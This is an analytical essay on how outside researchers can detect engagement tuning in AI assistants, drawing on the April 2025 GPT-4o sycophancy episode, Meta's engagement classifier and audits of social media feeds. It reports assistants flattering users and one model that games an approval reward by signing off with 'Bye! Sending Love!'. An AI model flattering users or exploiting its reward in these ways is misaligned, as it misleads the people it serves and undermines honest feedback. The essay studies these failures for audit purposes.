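The team trained a network to predict heart reactions and added its score to the existing rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, a small weight on this score raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. The assistant's tone became more positive and bubbly. Its helpfulness scores fell further as the weight grew, and its safety scores also slipped.

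When training pushed too hard on this reward, the model started ending its replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often give hearts as they close a conversation, so saying goodbye was an easy way to earn one. This fits the earlier prediction that training on approval produces pleasant farewells rather than reasons to stay. An auditor who tested only for clingy goodbyes would have found nothing wrong, even though the team had picked this signal partly for its link with retention. Comparing the tone and closing lines of successive versions would have been more likely to reveal the change.

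### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with several other changes that had each looked beneficial alone. The company believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

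The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the version because of the good results and later called this the wrong decision. On this account, the model's flattery was an unintended result of training on approval.

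The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate updates and A/B tested the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Staff called the winning version HH. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily.

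Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected. One member said HH felt off, and the article describes it as too eager to keep the conversation going and too lavish with praise. OpenAI released HH anyway. By then, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

OpenAI's post says that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, whereas three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss it. These statements could both be true if the channel was separate from the formal testing. More importantly, the post never mentions that people came back to HH more often, although it lists "usage patterns" among the things A/B tests measure. Someone who read only the post would see drift in training, but would not learn that return visits had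 counted in favour of the version OpenAI chose, as the Times reported.

Neither account gives the size of the gain in daily returns or how much it influenced OpenAI's decision to release HH. If OpenAI would have released HH on users' preferences alone, the gain made no difference, and it is doubtful that the release should be called engagement tuning. The launch records might show how much the gain mattered.

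Users noticed HH's flattery within days. One mocked it by asking about a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told the business idea had potential. But OpenAI then restored GG, a late March update that Hill and Valentino-DeVries also consider sycophantic, and did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August. People noticed a sudden jump in flattery more readily than a level they were used to. An auditor who compares each version only with the previous one could also miss flattery that was already there, so it helps to keep replies from much older versions.

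Versions before HH had also learned from what users liked. In a Wall Street Journal report, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) trace 4o's sycophancy to an internal shift towards user feedback. ChatGPT showed people pairs of replies millions of times a day and asked which they preferred. Staff called training on these choices LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". According to the report, early versions of 4o that relied heavily on this feedback were not appreciably better on internal tests of science or reasoning, and some staff warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe.

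Outsiders can look for the same pattern, a model that becomes more popular without becoming more capable, because they can run capability tests themselves. The pattern is only modest evidence of tuning toward engagement, since a model can learn to explain things more clearly, which users would rightly prefer, without answering more science questions correctly.

### User growth as a company goal

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI. According to four employees who spoke to the Times, he wrote that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

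A target like this does not prove that anyone tuned the assistant, because a company can add 5% to its daily users by advertising, entering new countries or having fewer outages, even if no existing user comes back more often. The complaint about the safer model is stronger evidence because it links the shortfall in use to how the assistant behaved.

The evidence from December is just as mixed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues report that such signals had significantly raised daily active users on the company's dashboards. But Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*, notes that Altman also wanted the top spot on LM Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose the better of two models' replies. Someone who only wanted better answers might also set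 that goal.

A target also does not show what happened to users. ChatGPT did not reach OpenAI's goal of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

OpenAI has since changed its main metric to "time-discounted revenue", the present value of its expected future revenue. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Has a New North Star, and It's Not More Users*, cites a Bloomberg report that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told staff to put revenue first. The new metric still rewards retention. If a subscriber to ChatGPT's $8-a-month Go plan has a 90% chance of renewing each month, the expected total is $8/(1 − 0.9), or $80, before discounting. At 95%, it doubles to $160. Brockman also linked revenue to using less computing power, which gives staff a reason to avoid needlessly long conversations.

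### Meta's engagement classifier

Li and colleagues at Meta have explained how a company can select for engagement before any user sees a new version. An A/B test at Meta takes seven days to measure engagement and typically covers only a handful of the candidates that teams want to compare. The researchers built a system that predicts the test results for an assistant that their paper does not name.

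The system begins with a classifier network, trained on records of real use, that reads a conversation and the assistant's reply and estimates whether the user will start a new session within six hours of the current one ending. To assess a candidate version, the team has it answer 4,832 fixed prompts taken from past conversations, averages the classifier's scores and subtracts the average for the current version. A formula fitted to past A/B tests then converts that difference, along with a few other facts about the candidate, into a predicted change in engagement. Meta withholds the formula's weights and most of its inputs, although it mentions formatting density and reply length in the supplement.

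The researchers compared predictions with results for 489 pairs of versions from 27 experiments. Their main test used the 113 pairs from the last eight experiments, which ran after they had fixed the formula. The system could predict a rise, predict a fall or make no call. Precision, $P$, is the share of its calls that matched a statistically clear result in the A/B test, and recall, $R$, is the share of clear results that it called correctly. The F1 score combines them:

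$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The system made 75 calls, of which 58 were correct, and the A/B tests produced 68 clear results. Precision was 77.3% (58/75), recall was 85.3% (58/68), and F1 was 81.1%. Without the formula, the classifier scored only 34.3% and called the wrong direction 31 times, compared with zero for the full system.

That contrast makes the full system look better than it is for everyday decisions. All 31 of those errors came from the 35 pairs of models from different capability tiers. The raw score tended to be higher for the less engaging version, and the formula corrected this largely by accounting for the tiers. In the 78 pairs from the same tier, F1 was 66.7% with the formula and 63.0% without it, a gap that could easily be chance.

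Meta uses the system mainly for comparisons within a tier, to help decide which training checkpoints (saved stages of a model) to A/B test and which system prompt variants to promote. Li and colleagues write that the classifier is not a training objective, and that launch decisions are still based on experiments and human review. Meta could still tune for engagement under these conditions, because a team can keep the checkpoint with the highest predicted engagement, and the experiments that follow also measure engagement.

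This kind of selection can add up even when the predictions are mediocre. Suppose a team has ten candidates whose true effects on engagement vary with a standard deviation of 1%. Shipping the best one would raise engagement about 1.5% more than shipping an average one. If the team chose using predictions that correlate only 0.5 with the true effects, the gain would be about 0.8%, and six such rounds in a year would add nearly 5%. An outsider comparing one release with the next would probably see nothing unusual.

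Li and colleagues write that "Engagement is not user welfare". They add that tuning towards engagement can reward needlessly long interactions, and that one cannot tell from a return within six hours whether the assistant was useful. Outside researchers could use the method to score successive versions of an assistant for predicted returns, if enough users gave them records to train on. The errors between tiers suggest that this would work better for small updates than for a new generation of models.

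### Which promises outsiders can check

Outsiders can check a provider's public statements about how its assistant behaves more easily than its statements about what the company optimises for. Fortune pointed out, for example, that the April 2025 update conflicted with the rule against flattering users in OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. Anyone could see the conflict by sending ChatGPT a bad business plan.

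| Public statement | Can outsiders check it? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant should not flatter users (OpenAI's Model Spec) | Yes, with prepared messages | Other ways of bringing people back |
| Updates will come with an explanation of known limitations (OpenAI, May 2025) | Yes, from release notes | Limitations the company has not looked for |
| Behaviour problems can block a launch even when A/B tests look good (OpenAI, May 2025) | Only with launch records | How serious a problem must be |
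| Success is not measured by time spent or clicks (OpenAI, August 2025) | Only with launch records | Daily, weekly and monthly returns |
| ChatGPT is not optimised for time spent (OpenAI, January 2026) | Only with training and launch records | Returns, daily users and number of messages |
| User trust and experience come before revenue (OpenAI, January 2026) | Only with records of decisions where they conflicted | How the company measures trust |
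| The engagement classifier is not a launch criterion (Li and colleagues) | Only with launch records | Engagement results from A/B tests |

OpenAI's two statements about time spent could both be true even if it tuned for return visits. Suppose people use one version three times a week for ten minutes each time and another five times a week for six minutes each time, so both take up thirty minutes a week. A company that ships the second because people return more often is tuning for engagement without optimising for time spent. OpenAI disclosed in its August 2025 post that it tracks returns, so Turley's target for daily users a couple of months later did not contradict the post.

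In a commentary on the ad plans, Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged OpenAI's pledge on time spent harder to keep than its other promises. Outsiders will also find it hard to detect a breach. Longer sessions would not prove one, since a more capable assistant may take on longer jobs. An outsider would need to know that OpenAI had preferred a version because its sessions were longer.

The promise to put trust before revenue has a similar problem. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that its early ad tests had no impact on "consumer trust metrics". Steady trust, like steady satisfaction ratings, would not rule out engagement tuning. Brockman's memo does not show that OpenAI has broken the promise, because a company can call revenue its most important business metric and still turn down profitable changes that would harm users. Records of OpenAI turning down such changes would be good evidence that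 it keeps the promise.

Anthropic objects to ads in Claude partly because they create an incentive to tune for engagement, and anyone can check whether Claude shows them. But the absence of ads removes only one motive, since providers that sell subscriptions also benefit when users return.

Meta has made the plainest statement, though about a different kind of product. Nie and colleagues write that its AI characters are "optimized directly for product engagement metrics". Outsiders don't need to infer the aim for these characters and can concentrate on how it affects users.

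### How much weight insiders and documents can bear

Some insiders have spoken under their own names, including Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI. She tested the company's technology after people became attached to Replika, a companion app that ran on it. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." Her account is good evidence that people inside OpenAI knew of the danger years before HH, but it isn't evidence of why the company later chose HH.

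Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 after two years of helping guide safety policies and shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). Her main worry was advertising. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* describes her concern that ads could exploit the medical fears, relationship problems and religious beliefs people had confided to ChatGPT.

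Hitzig also wrote that OpenAI already optimises for daily active users, probably by making the model more flattering. *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* makes clear that she took this from press reports. Her essay is therefore first-hand evidence of why she left, but it does not independently confirm the reporting in the Times or the Journal.

The anonymous accounts of HH deserve more weight than anonymous accounts usually do, because OpenAI had already confirmed much of the story. OpenAI wrote in its post that users in the A/B test liked the update, that some testers had doubts, and that the company went with the test results. Such admissions are more credible than denials, since a company has little reason to invent its own mistakes. The claim about daily returns comes from four unnamed employees who may have seen the same dashboard, so their accounts are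 not necessarily independent.

Lawsuits can also prompt admissions. After the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. This is evidence about the effects of heavy use, not about what the company was optimising for. Internal records that a court forces a company to hand over would be more useful evidence of its aims than a complaint, which sets out what the plaintiffs believe.

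Published papers have a different bias, because companies choose what to release. Chai had a method to promote, and Meta's paper on the classifier masks dates, model tiers and the identity of every experiment. A count of known cases would mostly measure which companies publish or have leaks, so it wouldn't show that Meta tunes for engagement more than a rival that has published nothing, or that the rival is hiding something.

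Documents come closest to proving intent when they record a conflict between engagement and another goal, because the company had to choose between them. OpenAI chose HH, the version that users liked and returned to, despite its own testers' doubts. It also released GPT-5, a less validating model that some users found cold, which a company interested only in engagement probably would not have done. In October 2025 it set the target for daily users, and by late November customers could choose a friendlier personality. The minutes of those two decisions would be better evidence of its priorities than any of its public statements.

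## What audits of social media ranking could and could not show

For about fifteen years, researchers have tried to work out from the outside what social media ranking systems do. Few of the companies were as open as Chai, so the researchers measured feeds without internal documents and sometimes without permission. They faced much the same problem as someone studying an assistant today, because a feed can keep people using it by showing them what they value or by making it hard to stop.

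### Accounts run by software

In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran more than a hundred automated accounts on TikTok, according to Online Journalism Awards' *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*. One of them, kentucky_96, lingered on sad videos. After 224 videos, or about 36 minutes, 93% of the videos TikTok showed the account were about sadness or depression, 9to5Mac reported. TikTok objected that the bots did not behave like real users, but feeds also narrowed quickly for bots programmed with several interests.

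The Journal's experiment showed how strongly TikTok's ranking responded to watch time, but not whether this served viewers badly. Someone who pauses on every sad video may want more of them, and a system designed only to please that person would also supply them. The Journal could not see what the same viewer would have watched without the recommendations.

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, built that comparison. They had the browsing records of 87,988 Americans over fifteen months and picked 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched. The other three followed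 fixed rules, such as always taking the top suggestion in the sidebar. The difference between the two kinds of path estimates what the person's own choices added:

$$\hat{y}^{\text{pref}} = y^{\text{expr}} - y^{\text{alg}}$$

Here $y^{\text{expr}}$ is how partisan the real person's videos were and $y^{\text{alg}}$ is how partisan the rule-following bot's videos were. The difference, $y^{\text{expr}} - y^{\text{alg}}$, was positive for all three rules and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. On average, people chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have led them to.

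A simpler bot audit might have reached the opposite conclusion, because a bot given a person's far-right history does receive some far-right suggestions. Those suggestions look damning only if they aren't compared with what that person went on to watch. Records of real viewing are also insufficient on their own, because they contain what people clicked but not what YouTube offered them.

Even this design doesn't fully separate the viewer's preferences from the algorithm's influence. The real viewer had also been clicking on YouTube's recommendations, so some of what the formula counts as preference may result from earlier suggestions. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also measured partisanship, not time spent, and a recommender could moderate people's politics while getting them to watch for longer.

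Bots also take a lot of work to run. *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* describes a small set of Samsung phones on which researchers created 21 new accounts a week in 2024, faking each phone's location and wiping the phone afterwards. They lost a run whenever a phone dropped its connection or TikTok flagged the account as a bot. The schedule allowed for 567 runs over 27 weeks, and the analysis used 381. The team had planned to continue until the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but data collection ended in November after TikTok stepped up its bot detection.

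### Asking users what they wanted to see

Audits that use bots cannot measure what users think of the posts they are shown. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) surveyed 806 Twitter users, recruited over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all of these tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see more like them.

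Twitter ranked tweets by predicted engagement, and had found in its own A/B tests that this ranking increased time on the platform. In the audit, ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Users said they wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but when the tweets were political, they wanted the ranked ones less, by 0.18.

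This is close to the test proposed earlier, which checks whether use and endorsed value diverge. Twitter would have passed on the overall rating, and the failure appeared only when Milli and colleagues looked at politics separately. An audit of an assistant probably needs a similar breakdown. Most conversations may be about emails and homework, so an average over all of them could hide a change in how the assistant treats lonely users.

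Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's twenty or so tweets by what that person said they wanted. The resulting tweets were less angry and less partisan, but partisanship fell almost entirely because people were shown fewer tweets from the other side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. So what people say they want is a useful check on engagement, but not an ideal to aim for.

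The audit covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Its comparison was also not fully independent of the algorithm, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has already shown them.

### Changing the feed without asking the platform

A browser extension can also change what people see. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues wrote one that intercepted the "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter). A language model scored each political post for partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved the highest-scoring posts up or down before the user saw them. The study lasted ten days, with the feed left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it.

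Moving these posts down cut participants' exposure to them by 91%. Those participants then felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while participants who were shown more of the posts felt about 2.5 degrees colder. Nearly three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so their answers were probably not just attempts to please the researchers.

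The effect on engagement is less clear. The 2024 preprint found no significant change in visits, time spent or the rate of likes. ScienceBlog reported that in the version published in 2025, people with the calmer feed spent somewhat less time on X and saw fewer posts, but engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* also reports less time and fewer likes. The effect was hard to measure precisely with a few hundred people per group. Participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day, but the median was 19, so a few very heavy users could hide a modest change among everyone else.

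Recruitment was another obstacle. More than 5,600 people began screening for one study, and 1,256 finished it. Many dropped out at the start because the extension worked only in desktop browsers.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) needed no extension for the main experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, because X already let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023 they paid people to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved opinions on several political questions to the right. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and had no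 clear effect on opinions.

The asymmetry probably arose because the ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, which they kept following after it was turned off. An experiment that only turned the algorithm off would have missed most of its effect. Gauthier and colleagues found no significant effect on wellbeing in either direction. General life satisfaction is a crude measure of whether someone benefited from a feed, so more engagement without more wellbeing may look more suspicious than it is.

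### Experiments run with the company

Platforms can change the feeds of far more people than an outside team can recruit. In 2020 Meta let academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the US election. In one, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023) gave a random share of consenting users a chronological feed for three months. More than 20,000 people took part on each platform. Users with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms but were no less polarised at the end.

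The fall in time spent when the feed was chronological is good evidence that Meta's ranking increased use, but time spent would also fall if the ranking had simply made the feed more helpful. A feed that puts a cousin's wedding photos at the top is more useful than one that starts with the newest post.

Other experiments in the project changed one thing at a time. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues cut posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 people and found no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. Another team removed reshared posts. Figures in Iyer (2023), *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, give a rough estimate of how this affected use. The control group spent 73% more time on Facebook than the average American user, and the group without reshares spent 64% more,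 a fall of about 5%. These figures also show that the volunteers were unusually heavy users.

On Facebook, the chronological feed contained over two-thirds more content from untrustworthy sources than the ranked feed, and about half as much uncivil content. Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views* explains the increase by noting that Meta's ranking demotes sources that repeatedly share misinformation. Turning off the algorithm therefore removed both a safety measure and the predictions of engagement, and the experiment couldn't separate their effects.

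Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the control group's ranked feed also changed in the middle of the study, because Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in an overlapping period, so the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the difference.

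Bagchi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure and dates don't exactly match those of the original study, and their criticism concerns misinformation, not time spent. It matters here because platforms don't publicly register changes to their ranking. The academics had registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, but Meta remained free to change the system they were studying. Bagchi and colleagues add that a company could improve its ranking when it knows researchers are watching. They don't show that Meta changed its ranking for this reason, and the election alone would have been a sufficient reason.

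Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) says that the academics had full independence and took no money from the company. Michael Wagner, the professor who observed the project, called the studies rigorous and trustworthy. But he had also described the project in print as "independence by permission", and he later explained on Tech Policy Press' podcast *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* why he thought it was not a model for future ones. According to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Does social media polarize voters?*, Meta's researchers had expected the feed experiments to find no big effects and pushed to finish those papers first. The order in which the papers appeared could give the public a reassuring first impression even if each paper was honest.

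### Paying people to stop

Economists have instead paid people to give up the product. Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2019), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, started with 2,743 American Facebook users. Among those willing to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections, they paid a random group to do so. Wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations. People also kept using Facebook less after the payments ended, and the amount they wanted for giving it up fell by 14%, as Chicago Policy Review's *Are We Better Off with Less Social Media?* notes.

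That fall in price weakens the case for treating people's willingness to keep using a product as proof of its value. Facebook had not become worse during their month away. They may have lost a habit or found other things to do, and either way their earlier price overstated what they would miss.

Later studies found smaller gains. The 2020 election project included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. Leaving Facebook improved people's emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and the gain from leaving Instagram was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, which reports an experiment during the 2022 French election, also pools the available studies and estimates an average gain of 0.05 standard deviations. A gain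 of that size would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 52nd percentile. A simple two-group experiment needs about 6,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Deactivation measures the effect of the whole product, so it can't show whether a company tuned for engagement or its product just happened to be habit-forming. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) looked more closely at why people use these products, following about 2,000 American smartphone users for some twelve weeks. One random group earned money for cutting its use of social media and a few similar apps over three weeks. Use fell by 39% and remained lower after the payments stopped, as one would expect if use is partly a habit. Another group received a tool for limiting its future screen time but no payment for using it, and its use fell by 16%. People who were content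 with their phone use would have had little reason to set limits strict enough to reduce it.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In a policy brief with the same title, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) put the share at about a third. This estimate depends on the model because nobody can observe the same people without their self-control problems. The 16% came directly from the experiment.

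Neither figure shows that a company caused the problem, since people also overuse things that nobody has tuned. Repeating the experiment before and after an update could help. If people given a limit tool cut their use of an assistant by 10% before the update and by 20% after it, the update probably made the assistant harder to stop using.

### What the leaked documents added

Facebook announced in January 2018 that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly exchanges between friends and family. Outsiders could see that angry and divisive posts did well under the new system, but not how it scored posts or what the company knew about the results.

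In September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published Facebook's system for scoring posts, taken from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, had copied. A like was worth one point, a reaction or a plain reshare five, and a significant comment thirty. A post with ten likes and four long, angry comments scored 130, more than a post with a hundred likes and no comments. According to the documents, Facebook adopted this scoring partly because it was worried that comments and other activity were declining. Its researchers later warned that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts, and European political parties told the company that they were posting more attacks because attacks now reached more people.

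The most telling record was a 2020 memo about a staff proposal to remove a boost for posts that the system predicted would spread through long chains of resharing. It reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, would not remove the boost widely if doing so materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the company's engagement measure. Facebook maintained that the 2018 change was meant to improve wellbeing, and that may well have been true when it was made. But the memo shows that by 2020 the company chose to protect its engagement measure over reducing a known harm.

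An audit of posts can't show whether a company knew what its ranking was doing. Milli and colleagues could show that Twitter's ranking favoured angry tweets, but the same tweets would have appeared whether Twitter had considered that effect and accepted it or had never checked for it.

### How researchers lost access

Platforms shut down some of the outside projects. New York University's Ad Observatory collected political ads from volunteers who had installed a browser extension. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of the project's researchers. The company said that the extension broke its rules on automated collection and that an order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required it to protect privacy. An FTC official replied publicly that the order allowed exceptions for good-faith research.

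About 1,500 volunteers sent posts from their Instagram feeds to AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit. The group reported that Instagram seemed to favour pictures of people showing bare skin. It ended the project in July 2021, after Facebook told it that the collection broke the platform's terms. AlgorithmWatch took this as a threat of legal action and said it could not risk a lawsuit, but Facebook denied threatening to sue.

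CrowdTangle was a Meta tool that let journalists and researchers track how public posts spread. Meta closed it in August 2024. Its replacement is open only to approved academics and nonprofit researchers, which excludes most newsrooms. Bagchi and colleagues add that X and Reddit had also become less transparent, and that Meta had not updated the dataset they analyzed since 2022. Even the audit by Milli and colleagues depended on Twitter, which supplied the chronological tweets through its programming interface.

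All these projects worked only while the platform tolerated them. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is the main legal response.

Assistants are easier to audit than social media feeds in one respect, because providers sell access to their models through an API and a researcher can send ten thousand messages without setting up phones to pose as ordinary users. But the replies people receive in the app are private. Millions of people may see the same Facebook post, and a tool like CrowdTangle could count them. Usually only one person sees an assistant's reply, so outside researchers must get real conversations from users or ask the provider for them.

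### The missing baseline

A feed algorithm chooses from posts that already exist, so researchers can compare its selection with another from the same period, such as the newest posts from accounts the person follows, and attribute the difference to the ranking. An assistant writes its answer to a question about a sore knee only when somebody asks, so there is no chronological version of the answer to compare it with.

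Suppose an auditor wants to know how much an assistant's design adds to its use of engagement hooks. The quantity to measure is

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_1(\cdot \mid x)}[h(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)}[h(y)]$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ is a reply, and $h(y)$ is 1 if the reply contains a hook and 0 if it doesn't. The assistant under test is $\pi_1$ and the baseline is $\pi_0$. Each term is just the share of replies with a hook, which the auditor can estimate by asking for many replies to the same conversation. The difficulty is choosing $\pi_0$.

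In a hypothetical case, 30% of the app's replies contain a hook, compared with 25% in last year's version, 10% when the same model runs without the app's instructions, and 40% in a rival's app. The auditor could truthfully report that the assistant is 5 points worse, 20 points worse or 10 points better, depending on the comparison.

| Possible baseline | What the difference measures | How it can mislead |
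|---|---|---|
| An earlier version | Everything that changed since then | The earlier version may already have been tuned |
| The same model through the API | The app's instructions and other software | Habits from training appear on both sides |
| The model before fine-tuning, where it is public | Everything added after pretraining | That model doesn't behave like an assistant at all |
| A rival's assistant | Differences between the companies' choices | Both companies may have tuned for engagement |
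| The same reply with the hook edited out | The effect of the hook on the user | Someone has to decide what counts as a hook |
| How long the user planned to stay | Use beyond the plan | People change their plans for good reasons |

None of these baselines is neutral, but neither was the chronological feed, which removed Facebook's safety measures and drew on accounts that earlier recommendations had encouraged people to follow. Still, every study could use it as a common standard, so results from Twitter in 2023 and Facebook in 2020 were roughly comparable. Auditors of assistants could regain some of that comparability by agreeing on a few baselines in advance and reporting all of them. If an assistant looks worse than its predecessor, its own model without the app, and its rivals, its provider would struggle to excuse the result by objecting to any one comparison.

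Saving old replies is the cheapest of these precautions, and it can't wait, because outsiders can no longer test a model once its provider retires it without ever releasing the weights. A researcher who sends the same few thousand conversations to every major assistant each month and saves the replies will have a baseline for detecting changes that nobody suspects yet.

Auditors can also create a pool of replies to compare where none exists. They could ask an assistant for ten answers to the same message, show them to the person who wrote it, and ask which would have served them best. If six of the ten end with a hook, but people choose such a reply only a quarter of the time, the assistant produces more hooks than its users want. Milli and colleagues applied this stated-preference test to tweets. Auditors should ask some days after the conversation, because OpenAI's experience with 4o suggests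 that people favor flattery when they choose on the spot.

### Adapting the designs

The YouTube method also works for comparing single replies from an AI assistant. A researcher can take a real conversation, stop it after the twentieth message and give the identical history to two versions of the assistant. The method doesn't work beyond that one reply. The YouTube bot could keep watching the videos that the real person had watched, because the videos were the same whatever YouTube recommended. In a conversation, the person's next message answered a particular reply, and it may make no sense after a different one. Longer comparisons therefore need live people or simulated ones, and scripted tests are one way to run them.

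Browser extensions could reveal more about assistants than they have about feeds. An extension could hide suggested follow-ups, or delete the closing offer from a reply, for a random half of volunteers and record how long each volunteer stays and when they return. This would not require the provider's consent, and it would measure how a particular hook affects use, which no collection of replies can do. The deleted offer would remain in the model's conversation history, so a user who typed "yes" for some other reason might get a confusing answer. The method would exclude phone users, as it did for Piccardi and colleagues, and detecting a small change in use would take thousands of people.

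Researchers could run a simpler experiment using existing settings. Where an app lets people turn off memory or choose a less friendly personality, researchers can pay a randomly chosen group to change the setting, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X. They should recruit both people who start with the setting on and people who start with it off. Someone who has relied on an assistant's memory for a year may turn it off but keep the habits it created for weeks. Researchers who studied only such people might wrongly conclude that memory has no effect on use.

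Researchers could pay people to stop using an assistant, as they did with Facebook, without needing a baseline version for comparison. The results would be harder to interpret, because people who give up a good assistant may do worse work, which could hide a benefit from breaking a habit. Researchers would have to measure what participants got done as well as how they felt.

Only the provider can randomly assign thousands of people to two versions of the model itself, so joint studies are still worth doing, but on terms that the 2020 project lacked. The control group's version should stay fixed for the whole study. If a security problem makes that impossible, the provider should give the researchers a dated log of every change to the model, the system prompt and the app. Without such a log, the few days when OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update was live would look like noise in a three-month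 study.

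## Scripted tests of the assistant's behaviour

In a scripted test, researchers or simulated users send prepared messages to an assistant and score its replies. Researchers can run the test without the provider's cooperation and repeat it the day after an update. Such a test can show that hooks have become more common, or that the assistant uses them mostly on certain people. It can't show whether hooks bring anyone back, because no real user takes part.

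### Building a test

The best tasks are those with an obvious end, such as converting a recipe from four servings to six or writing an email to cancel a gym membership. Once the user has the email, anything the assistant says to keep the conversation going is easy to spot. A conversation about changing careers has no obvious end, so raters would disagree about whether the assistant's questions were helping the user or just prolonging the conversation.

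A second language model usually plays the user, working from a written description. Researchers can have it play someone in a hurry, someone who likes to chat, and someone who mentions living alone since a divorce, each asking for the same gym email. If the assistant uses far more hooks with the divorced user, it is probably responding to signs of loneliness, because the task hasn't changed.

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) built 30 such users by combining each of five psychological vulnerabilities, such as depression or insecure attachment, with each of six aims, such as getting reassurance or relying on the chatbot emotionally. They ran each user three times against nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. They also simulated psychologically healthy people with the same six aims, and the chatbots behaved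 significantly better with them. The simulated users were told to provoke a failure and could stop once they got one. This finds problems efficiently but would inflate a hook rate, so in a hook test the simulated user should only try to get the task done.

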